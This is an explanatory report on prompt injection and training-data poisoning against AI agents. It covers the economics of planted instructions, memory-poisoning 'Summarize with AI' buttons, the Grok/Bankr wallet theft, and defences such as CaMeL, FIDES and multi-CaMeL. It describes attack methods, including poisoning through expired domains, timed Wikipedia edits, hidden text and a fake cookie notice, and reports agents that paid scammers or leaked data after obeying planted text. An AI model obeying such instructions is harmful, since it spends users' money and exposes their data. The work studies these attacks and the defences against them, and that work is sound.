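Brand owners used the courts to take over the shops' web addresses. Two firms acting for them seized nearly 40,000 addresses in about two years, but these included only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study (3.9%). The spammers redirected visitors from 187 of those 290 to new shops, on average within one or two weeks. A new address costs a few dollars, while the legal work to seize one can cost 50 to 100 times as much.

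For *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated an influential network of hacked sites used for search spam. The network was modest in size and its membership changed slowly, which they took as a sign that defenders were doing little to disrupt it.

### Content timed for a known crawl

Programs that collect training data also visit the web, often on a published schedule. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could be sure of getting chosen material into the data used to train AI models. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, whereas a planted instruction works only while it is in the model's context. Both require the attacker to put text or images where a program will collect them.

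Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

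The researchers bought a few of these domains to find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, and served only error messages from them. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. This made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the method, and found none.

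Their second finding concerns Wikipedia, which publishes a complete copy of its text twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a copy made before then keeps the bad edit permanently. Because the copying schedule was predictable, an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article. The researchers concluded from past edits that an outsider could have got changes into the published copies of about 6.5% of English articles. The median was 8.2% across the 35 other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and considered such rates unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits and blocks suspicious editors.

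For the image datasets, the researchers recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Six datasets now include these hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. However, three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release did not include hashes. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

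For Wikipedia, the paper suggests copying articles in random order or holding each copy back to give trusted editors time to correct it. It estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia changed its procedure. The paper also offers no complete solution for general web archives such as Common Crawl, which have no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to correct it.

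Checking the wholesaler's page against a hash of yesterday's version wouldn't help the café's agent, which visits because the prices and reviews change. Having a moderator read new reviews before they appear would suit the café better, but its owner would then find out later about a bad batch of flour.

### Rules on manipulating AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of search spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), this added no new rules but clarified that existing ones apply to the AI summaries above search results and to Google's conversational search. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains that Google can act against sites that use spam tactics to get their brands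 into these answers.

In its webmaster guidelines for Bing, Microsoft tells site owners not to add prompt injections aimed at the language models Bing uses, and warns that sites that do may lose their ranking or disappear from the results.

It is less clear how the companies enforce these rules against planted text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* warned that common tips for getting a brand into AI answers might now break Google's policies. The same site reported in late June that Google had finished rolling out a spam update, but the timing alone doesn't show that the update targeted planted instructions.

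Google's wording also refers only to AI responses in its own search service, and Bing's only to the models Bing uses. Neither is written for an agent that fetches a wholesaler's page directly. A fake documentation site that manipulates its search ranking still breaks Google's older rules. A blogger's hidden request for a sea shanty is harder to classify, because the blogger wants to disrupt AI systems in general, not promote something in Google Search.

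### How far the comparison with search goes

Like search spam, planted instructions can be hidden from human readers, and once someone has written a line, copying it onto another thousand pages takes almost no extra work. One old way of hiding text, white on a white background, is still in use. Walsh (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that it has now turned up in a US court filing.

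The comparison with search spam is weaker on enforcement. A few search engines controlled most of the traffic spammers wanted. If Google demoted a page, it did so for everyone who searched there, and the spammer lost customers. But many companies and individuals run AI agents, so a page that one developer blocks remains available to the others.

Search engines still have some influence over agents that use them to find pages. The fraudulent sites Zscaler reported relied on search poisoning, so demoting them would have kept many agents away. Demotion would not protect an agent that reads a fixed list of pages, a feed or new GitHub issues. Penalties could also hurt site owners who did nothing wrong. If Google removed the wholesaler's site because of one customer's review, the wholesaler would lose visitors over text it didn't write. The owners of hacked university sites faced a similar risk.

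The variety of agents also makes an attacker's work harder. Search spammers could concentrate on Google's crawler and ranking method, but someone who plants an instruction faces many models that respond differently to the same text, as they did in Zscaler's test of the fake licence.

The other major difference is that agents can act. A poisoned search result put a page in front of a person, who still had to click on it, believe it and enter a card number. An agent with the right tools can make the payment itself within minutes of reading the page. When Google removed a scam page a day after it appeared, it protected people who had not yet found it. Removing a planted instruction after a day would likewise protect agents that had not yet read it, but it would not recover payments or files that other agents had already sent.

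## What planting instructions costs and what it could earn

An instruction costs very little to plant, but nobody appears to have published figures on what one earns. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities and subtracts the cost:

return = readings × share obeyed × share of agents with the needed power × gain per success − cost

A reading is one instance of a model taking in the text. Power means the ability to follow the text's instructions, such as paying by card, without a person's approval. The formula is useful only for authors who want money or customers, not for a blogger who wants to spoil scraped text.

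### Eighteen dollars from 100,000 readings

Suppose a page asks agents for $3, as the fake software licence did.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Share obeyed | 0.6% | Measured by Khodayari and colleagues for closed models, but only when summarising pages |
| Share of those agents able to pay | 1% | Assumed |
| Gain per success | $3 | The price on the fake licence page, assuming the author keeps all of it |

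100,000 × 0.006 × 0.01 × $3 = $18

The models follow the planted instructions 600 times, and the agent can pay in six of those cases. The author of the instructions collects $18, which might not cover the cost of registering and hosting the site.

The result depends heavily on how often agents obey. The author would collect $75 at the 2.5% rate measured for closed models reading plain text. If agents obeyed 15% of the time, roughly the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test, the figure would be $450. At the 0.1% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview on one benchmark, it would be $3. The two assumed inputs are even less certain, because nobody has published how many agents read a typical page or how many can pay without approval.

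The $18 is also an average that few authors would receive. If the 0.6% comes from one text in 100 that works 60% of the time, 99 of the 100 authors would earn nothing and the other would earn $1,800.

The inputs also affect one another. People who give an agent a payment card may choose a more resistant model, in which case agents that can pay would obey planted instructions less often. A higher price raises the gain from each success, but more agents will run into a spending limit. An agent that reads the same page every day is one possible victim, not many, and its owner may cancel the card after the first odd charge.

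### Why promotion turns up more often than theft

If the same page asked for a recommendation instead of money, the author would get 600 altered summaries from the 100,000 readings, because an agent can praise a product without being able to make payments. Promotion would earn more than the $3 request if the altered summaries were worth more than three cents each on average, counting any that nobody reads as worth nothing. In an invented example, if one summary in 1,000 led to a sale with a $50 profit, each would be worth five cents on average, and all 600 would be worth $30.

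The counts fit this reasoning. Khodayari's team found 1,521 texts meant to improve someone's reputation and 13 meant to extract secrets, a ratio of 117 to 1. However, one site accounts for 541 of the reputation texts, all from one template that tells AI systems to treat its pages as the authoritative source and cite them. Counting hosts instead of texts gives a fairer comparison of 139 to 10, or about 14 to 1.

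The survey's categories don't include requests for money, so its figures can't show how common pages like the fake licence are.

Differences in return are probably only part of the explanation. Far more people run ordinary businesses than commit fraud, and a business already has a website, so adding a line costs it almost nothing. It can also promote itself under its own name, while a thief needs a way to receive money without being caught. Thieves also have more reason to evade the phrase searches behind these counts.

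### Google's explanation for the lull

In the formula's terms, Google attributes the lack of serious attacks to a high cost and a low share of agents with the needed power. It expects both to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, a Help Net Security article by Pogorelec (2026), gives an example of the falling cost. The security company Bitsight found criminals selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI model and bill an account for it. The keys' owners pay for the attackers' computing. The tool scans for weaknesses and doesn't plant instructions, so it supports Google's point about automation in general more than Google's forecast for planted text.

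Google's argument doesn't account for newer models obeying planted instructions less often, which works against attackers. If the share of agents able to pay rose tenfold, to 10%, and the share of planted instructions obeyed fell tenfold, to 0.06%, the page in the example would still bring in $18. But attempts could become more common, because a lower cost makes an attack worth trying even for a poor return.

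### What email spam earned

A business can survive on a tiny success rate if each attempt is cheap enough. In spring 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, they tracked almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy. These led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or about one attempted purchase for every 12 million emails.

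Those 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on so few orders, and the researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

Anyone who paid the going rate to send the spam would have lost money. At a little under $80 per million emails, sending the messages the researchers tracked would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times the value of the orders. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so did not pay that rate.

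| | Storm's pharmacy spam | The $3 page in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | About 1 in 12 million emails | About 1 in 17,000 readings |
| Income per million | About $8 | $180 |
| Who pays for delivery | The sender | The agent's owner |
| Who controls the volume | The sender | Whoever runs the agents |

The planted page looks far better per reading than Storm does per email, although the page's figures rest on assumed inputs. But Storm could send millions of emails an hour, while the page's author has to wait for agents to arrive. To match Storm's $7,000 a day, the page would need about 39 million readings a day, which is hard to imagine for a page about an obscure software error.

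### A market among marketers

The clearest evidence of commercial demand comes from Microsoft (2026), which studied "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. These buttons open the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Some requests also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Many assistants now save such information and use it in later conversations.

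Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one was a security company. Some of the requests were meant to store whole passages of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses, and none were known criminals.

Unlike text left for unattended agents, these buttons need a person to click them, so the number of clicks limits how often a model reads the request. The request arrives as the user's own message, which gives the model more reason to follow it than if it were a line on a fetched page. One success could also influence many later answers, so the gain from each may be larger. If the café owner clicked such a button on a rival supplier's site, the saved preference could also affect the daily stock report,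 provided the scheduled agent used the same memory.

With existing tools, a company can try planting instructions without employing anyone who understands the method. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made code package and website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to become more visible in AI answers. Google also found an elaborate promotional instruction that an automated SEO suite seemed to have written and inserted into a website's text.

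The tools show that companies hope to benefit, but they don't show whether any company has. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the request or whether any company gained a customer. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports about its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells Copilot and the security software it recommends for finding these links, so it has reasons to stress the danger and its own protections.

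### Criminal tools and one known loss

The August reports of criminal tools for attacking agents, including Underhill's, are based on research Proofpoint published in July. A subscriber who used such a tool to plant requests for $3 would earn about $18 per 100,000 readings, and would need more than 830,000 readings a month to cover even the cheapest fee, about $150. Buyers presumably hope for something more valuable, such as passwords or financial records.

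One of the PDF files Proofpoint examined passed all the malware scanners on VirusTotal. Ordinary scanners may therefore miss an instruction written in plain language, but this result doesn't show that an agent would obey it. Advertisements on criminal forums are also weak evidence of what a tool can do, because a seller can make money from subscriptions even if the buyers make none. The security company Sophos collected advertisements for a range of AI crime tools but had not checked whether the tools worked as claimed.

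One attack on an agent caused a large, known loss, though it didn't come through a web page. On 4 May 2026, someone on X sent a message in Morse code to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok replied with a transfer instruction, and Bankr, a service that provides cryptocurrency wallets to X accounts, carried it out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the stolen tokens at about $174,000 and quotes Bankr's confirmation that prompt injection was the cause. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000.

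People identified and contacted the attacker, who returned 80% of the funds, according to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, a brief summary of another outlet's report. If that is right, the attacker kept about $35,000.

This attack needed only one agent because that agent could transfer a large sum without anyone's approval. Agents would have to read the $3 page almost a billion times for it to bring in $174,000. The case is therefore weak evidence about text planted for any agent that happens to find it, but it shows why limiting transfers can matter more than making a model refuse slightly more often.

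### Which defence lowers which term

| Term | What defenders can do | Does it also work against promotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Remove planted posts and demote fake sites in search results | Yes |
| Share obeyed | Train models to resist, filter pages and preserve their structure | Yes |
| Share with the needed power | Withhold payment tools or require approval | No |
| Gain per success | Cap payments, freeze accounts and refund victims | Only if users check recommendations before buying |
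| Cost to the author | Ban accounts, prosecute and penalise sites in search rankings | Yes, especially against businesses that depend on search |

Because the first four terms multiply, cutting any one of them by 90% cuts the income by 90%. Requiring approval for every payment could bring the income from the $3 page close to zero, even if models followed the planted instructions just as often, but it would not prevent the 600 altered summaries. A business that promotes itself through altered summaries has more to lose from a search penalty than a fraudster with a disposable address, so tougher search penalties may work better against it.

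No defence is likely to remove all planted text. If the $3 page earned only $1.80, someone who had to pay for a site or a tool would lose money, but the owner of an existing site could still leave the line in place at no cost.

### Reasons to doubt that it pays

Fraud aimed at agents has to compete with frauds that already work well against people. Proofpoint expects more criminals to target agents as useful applications become more common. In the meantime, criminals can add text for agents to a fraud aimed at people, as happened with the fake licence page and the October invoice emails.

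This makes it risky to infer profit from the fact that people keep planting instructions. The researchers who studied Storm could reason that its operators would not keep sending spam at a loss, because they could have used the same resources for something else. A hidden line on an existing scam page uses almost no resources, so its author might leave it there for years even if no agent ever obeyed it.

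SC Media reported that the fake licence page's wallet had not received any payment of the requested sum either, although card payments would not appear there.

### What data would settle it

Payment companies hold the most direct evidence on theft. Stripe and PayPal could count the payments to accounts named in published cases, and ask the customers who complained whether an agent had made the purchase. Thousands of small payments from agents would support the security companies' view that attackers already use planted text as a weapon, while a handful would suggest that the people planting it are still experimenting.

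Website hosts could supply data for the formula by reporting how many AI agents visit pages with known planted text, and the companies that run the agents could report how many of those agents can pay without approval. Researchers could estimate a fraudulent site's sales from test orders, as an earlier team did with counterfeit shops.

Promotion requires a different test, because a customer who follows a biased recommendation has no reason to complain. Microsoft or another company that makes an assistant could count how many clicks on the buttons led to a saved memory, then compare later recommendations to the users with those memories against recommendations to similar users who never clicked. To put a price on the difference, researchers would also need sales figures from the companies that installed the buttons.

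## Tracking where text came from, from the feed to the agent's action

A defence based on provenance depends on knowing who wrote the text, whereas filtering out planted instructions or training a model to refuse them depends on recognising them. A publisher can sign an item before sending it, the agent's software can sort text by origin as it arrives, and the agent's tools can block actions prompted by text from strangers. Signing does the least against planted instructions, because it proves who wrote the text but not that the writer meant well. Restricting the agent's actions according to the text's origin stopped every attack in several benchmark tests, but left many ordinary tasks unfinished.

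### Signing an item before anyone reads it

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the publisher keeps secret and one that it makes public. The publisher's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the item and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the item. A match shows that whoever holds the secret key signed exactly this text. The reader still needs a reliable way to tell the wholesaler's public key from an impostor's.

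Ordinary web encryption lets the café's agent check that it has reached the right server and that nobody altered the page on the way, but that protection ends when the page arrives. A signature stays with the item, so an agent can still check the signature after another site has copied the item into its own feed or an archive has stored it for a year.

The Atom feed format, standardised in 2005 as RFC 4287, lets publishers sign a whole feed or a single entry. Signed entries suit agents that read combined feeds, since each entry keeps its original publisher's signature. An aggregator may note which feed an entry came from, but adding this note to a signed entry breaks the signature, so the standard advises publishers to include it before signing. Programs that can't check a signature must process the feed anyway. Signed feeds are still uncommon, and common feed readers don't check for signatures.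 RSS, the other main format, has no built-in signing feature.

HTTP Message Signatures, published as RFC 9421 in 2024, work for any web page. The server signs selected parts of its response, such as particular headers. To protect the page itself, it must also add and sign a header containing a hash of the content. Otherwise, someone could change the page without invalidating the signature. In the best-known use on the web so far, agents sign their requests so that sites can recognise them, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began doing in 2025. This helps a site decide which agents to admit, but it gives the agent no information about the page.

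Content credentials come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. A credential is a signed record of who made a file and how they edited it. Makers of cameras and image software have adopted credentials more than text publishers have. Plain text has nowhere to attach such a record, so C2PA's method for text stores it as invisible characters. An agent's software may lose these characters when it converts a page, and it makes sense for security filters to delete them, because attackers also hide instructions in invisible characters.

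An archive can also publish a hash of each item it holds. Common Crawl stores one with every page, which lets a researcher confirm that a copy hasn't changed since the crawl. But if a page already contained a planted line when Common Crawl fetched it, a copy with that line will still match the hash.

### Valid signatures on planted text

If every site had signed its pages, nearly all of the 12,075 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl would have arrived with a valid signature. About four fifths of the planted text was in parts of the page that site operators controlled, and an operator who plants an instruction can sign it. A signature on the whole page would also cover the other fifth, because the site delivers its customers' reviews along with its own text. Lines that somebody inserted without access to the signing key would not have had a valid signature.

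Signing works against impostors and tampering. The fake DeBank site could not have produced the real company's signature, and the unauthorised Cline release lacked the usual record of origin. However, the fake site could have signed its pages with its own key, and an agent that didn't know the real company's key would have seen a valid signature. Signing also fails if an intruder steals the key or takes over a server that signs everything automatically.

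A hostile publisher who signs every item with the same key is easier to block, but can create a new key for free. The sellers of counterfeit goods who replaced their seized web addresses within weeks would have replaced a key even more easily.

### Labels for each person's passage

The wholesaler's page has several authors, so the agent needs a label for each passage, not just for the page. The site is best placed to supply these labels because its database normally stores reviews separately from product descriptions and records which account posted each review. The distinction is lost only when the site assembles the page and the agent's software converts it to plain text.

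Some labels of this kind already exist for search engines. Since 2019 Google has let sites mark links that users posted, and Schema.org, a widely used vocabulary, lets sites identify a review and its author. Entries in Atom feeds also name an author. Agents could use this information if their software kept it.

Nothing forces a site to label its text honestly, so a safer rule would let labels lower an agent's trust but never raise it. A scam site would gain nothing by calling its own text trustworthy. The café owner would decide how far to trust the wholesaler, and the wholesaler's labels could mark the reviews as less trustworthy than the rest. Where a site supplies no labels, software can try to find the passages that users wrote, as Kaya and colleagues' program did on ten shops.

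Contributor labels would have separated 2,344 of the 12,075 instructions in Common Crawl (19%) from text that the site's operator controlled. For many unattended agents, those instructions matter more than their share suggests. The café owner, for example, chose the wholesaler and can stop dealing with it if it behaves badly, but did not choose the people who write the wholesaler's reviews.

### Checks on arrival

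The simplest check is a list of sites that the agent may read. It would have kept an agent away from Zscaler's fake documentation, but it would also prevent the open-ended searching that many owners want. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes most agents now in use as relying on either a defensive prompt or a handmade list of what they may do, and warns that both can fail silently. Microsoft was announcing its own alternative, but the criticism also applies to lists of sites, because a single review on an approved site may contain planted instructions.

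An agent's software can also keep a page's structure when it converts the page. Models followed planted text less often when given that structure, and keeping it also preserves the boundaries needed for contributor labels.

Another check compares what a person would see with what the agent receives. Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisible text as a warning sign. An agent that received only the visible page would have missed about 98% of the instructions whose visibility they could determine. The figure is probably lower for other planted text, since Unit 42 found a much larger visible share. Legitimate pages also hide useful material, such as collapsed product details and image descriptions for blind visitors. And an attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction in a review, where it looks like any other customer's comment.

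Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed another limit of this check in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. For agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, they tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code. An attacker could defeat the comparison by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The notice appeared both on the screen and in the code, so the two matched, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

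Software can also delay new or changed items. To detect changes, it would have to keep its own hash of each item, because Atom publishers only have to update an entry's date for changes they consider significant. A delay gives moderators time to remove a bad post, as Carlini and colleagues suggested for copies of Wikipedia, but it doesn't help on a site that nobody moderates. With contributor labels, the café's software could hold reviews for a day and pass on prices immediately. A security team's threat feed is harder to delay, because a warning can lose its value within hours.

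### CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025, which assumes that a model may obey planted text and limits what happens if it does. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind Bob about a meeting.

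1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that will fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must return an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
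5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the message goes out. If not, the user can be asked to approve it.

An instruction in the email can't add a step, because the program already exists. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The earlier two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 had this flaw. CaMeL deals with it by tagging every value with its origin. The tag stays with the value as it is processed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, gives an example in which an address extracted from an untrusted email remains untrusted.

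The tags also record who may read each value (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A policy can therefore stop the agent from sending a private document to someone not allowed to read it, even if the plan is harmless.

Agents with this protection complete fewer tasks. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging accounts, which researchers can also run with planted attacks. The CaMeL team's main result was 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites a published result of 54% for CaMeL with the older GPT-4o model, and reports that the same model without protection completed 83% in the paper's own test. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only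 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have contributed to the low score.

CaMeL's design causes some of these failures. The privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output without seeing it, which works only if the format is known in advance. It also can't plan a task whose steps are in the data, such as working through a to-do list. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

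### FIDES hides untrusted text behind variables

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time and adjusts as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both documents may read it.

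In a simple agent that uses such labels, reading one email from a stranger marks everything afterwards as untrusted, so the agent can no longer take important actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model about it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy.

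Sometimes the main model needs to know something about the hidden text before it can choose a next step. Costa and colleagues let it read an answer from the quarantined model in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A stranger can influence that answer but can't fit a new instruction into it. The policy can therefore allow an action that depends on an untrusted yes or no but block one that depends on untrusted free text.

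On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. FIDES reduced that to 21 without its policy checks and to none with them, so hiding text alone did not stop every attack. The protected agent completed about 50% of ordinary tasks, averaged over the four kinds of account, compared with about 84% for the unprotected basic agent. The paper's headline result is an 8-point gain, but that is relative to a basic agent under the same kind of policy. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the gain rose to 16 points.

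Three features of the test make these results look better than they might in use. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, which amounts to knowing in advance where the attacks would be. When they counted successful attacks by hand, they left out those that changed only the wording of an answer. They also tested a version without the restricted answers, which they found unnecessary for most of AgentDojo's tasks.

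Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. In several banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Software can't tell a bill the user wants to pay from a stranger's demand for money if both are instructions in an untrusted file.

### Ordering flour through FIDES

Suppose the café owner lets the agent order flour. The saved task is to report the price, summarise new reviews, and order four sacks if the price is under £20 and no new review reports a bad batch. With FIDES, including restricted answers, the morning run could go like this:

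1. The agent's software fetches the page. It labels the price as trusted, because the owner relies on the wholesaler for prices, and the reviews as untrusted.
2. The main model sees the price, with a variable name in place of each review.
3. The quarantined model summarises the reviews, and FIDES stores the summary as another untrusted variable.
4. The main model asks the quarantined model whether any review reports a bad batch, and allows only yes or no.
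5. If the answer is no and the price is low enough, the main model calls the ordering tool. The product, quantity and delivery address all come from the owner.
6. The policy allows the order, because strangers contributed only a yes or no.
7. The agent sends its report, including the summary.

The reviewer who asked for a banana bread recipe can't add bananas to the order, because the main model never reads the review. But the quarantined model might put the recipe in the summary, and the owner would find it in the report. FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. A review that promotes a rival supplier could reach the owner the same way, so such a system offers little protection against planted recommendations.

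A reviewer can also stop the order by falsely reporting weevils in the flour. The reviewer doesn't need to plant an instruction, because the owner asked the agent to take complaints into account. The policy limits the damage to a missed order; without it, the same reviewer might have been able to make the agent order 400 sacks.

All of this depends on the labels in the first step. If the page arrives as one block of plain text, the software can't separate the price from the reviews. If it labels the whole block as trusted, the main model will read the reviews. If it labels the whole block as untrusted, the quarantined model will have to find the price, and a reviewer could influence that result too.

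### Passing work between agents

Many systems now divide a job among several agents, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that labels can get lost between them. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent summarised the results and passed the summary in a request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

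Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but text that the first two had correctly treated as untrusted became trusted when it reached the third as a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this weakness exists in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, assuming that the agents can use their tools freely and pass results to one another. In any such system, some user request will let the untrusted data change the system's plan.

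The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data with its labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. These are averages over five models, with 949 attacks on each.

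On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Stronger models seem to be better at planning around data they can't see.

Another successor to CaMeL, published by Nikolaou and colleagues in 2026, checks the plan before any tool runs. Their software maps every path the plan could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer without approval. If it finds one, the model gets a description of the problem and can try again. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had warned that even CaMeL's restricted form of Python makes plans hard to analyse,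 and proposed a simpler language designed for security.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Their plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo, because the model had to plan ahead for every pop-up and failed click. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction. The fake cookie notice worked despite CaMeL because the plan already included closing cookie notices, so the attacker could supply one without adding a step.

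CaMeL and FIDES also trust the descriptions of their tools. *PACE* (2026) considers agents whose planning model reads descriptions that an attacker may have written. A malicious skill from ClawHub would be an example, since its instructions arrive as part of the agent's own tooling.

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. According to Microsoft, labels pass automatically from one tool call to the next, and the software enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. The release makes the method easier to adopt but doesn't show how many agents use it. Developers still have to decide which data to trust.

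### Nobody to ask at six in the morning

Meta proposed a simpler safeguard at the end of October 2025, its "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. It needs supervision, from a person or another reliable check.

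The café's agent has all three properties if it reads reviews, logs in to an account with a saved card, and places orders. To comply, the owner could stop it from reading reviews or from placing orders, the same trade-off as under the rule that David C cites. Willison (2025) objects in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, that Meta's rule still allows an agent to combine untrusted input with the power to change things, and that these two properties can be enough for harm. Even without access to private data, the café's agent could order far too much flour if it read strangers' reviews.

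The rule applies to a single session, so the owner might have one agent read the reviews and another place the order. But if the first agent's report becomes the second agent's instructions, the planted text can pass between them, as it did in the job-application test. Splitting the work is safer if the first agent can pass on only a yes or no.

More elaborate systems also ask a person about uncertain cases. CaMeL can ask about an unfamiliar address, and RTBAS, a related system described in *PACE*, asks the user when its automatic checks are inconclusive. An unattended agent can only skip the action, wait, or follow a limit its owner set earlier. Waiting is usually safest, but an attacker can then stall the work by planting text that keeps triggering approval requests. An owner who wakes to 20 such requests may also approve them all without reading them. Willison and the CaMeL team both worry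 about this kind of approval fatigue.

Agents can be designed to ask for human approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, whose planning model is given the security policy and tries to plan the task within it. On AgentDojo and another benchmark, it finished more tasks and relied less on people than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving them to the planner.

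CaMeL writes its plan from the request alone, so the owner of a scheduled task could review the plan once, when saving the task, and the agent could reuse it every morning. The owner could also approve a fixed supplier and a maximum order then, and would later need to decide only about surprises, such as a new payment address. The research doesn't seem to have tested this advantage of scheduled tasks.

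A scheduled agent also loses less from being limited to one job. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that recommends designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This seriously restricts a general assistant but hardly affects an agent that only checks flour.

### The case for training and filters

All these systems take work to set up and complete fewer tasks, so many developers would prefer to train models better and filter what the models read. Bhagwatkar and colleagues make a strong case for filters. They placed a second language model between the agent and its tools, gave it the user's request, and told it to remove anything suspicious from each tool result. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack succeeded and the agent still completed 74% of ordinary tasks. Using the filter didn't require retraining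 the main model or writing policies for individual tools.

| System on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, GPT-4o | 58% | 83% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
| Filter between agent and tools, GPT-4o | 0% | 74% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
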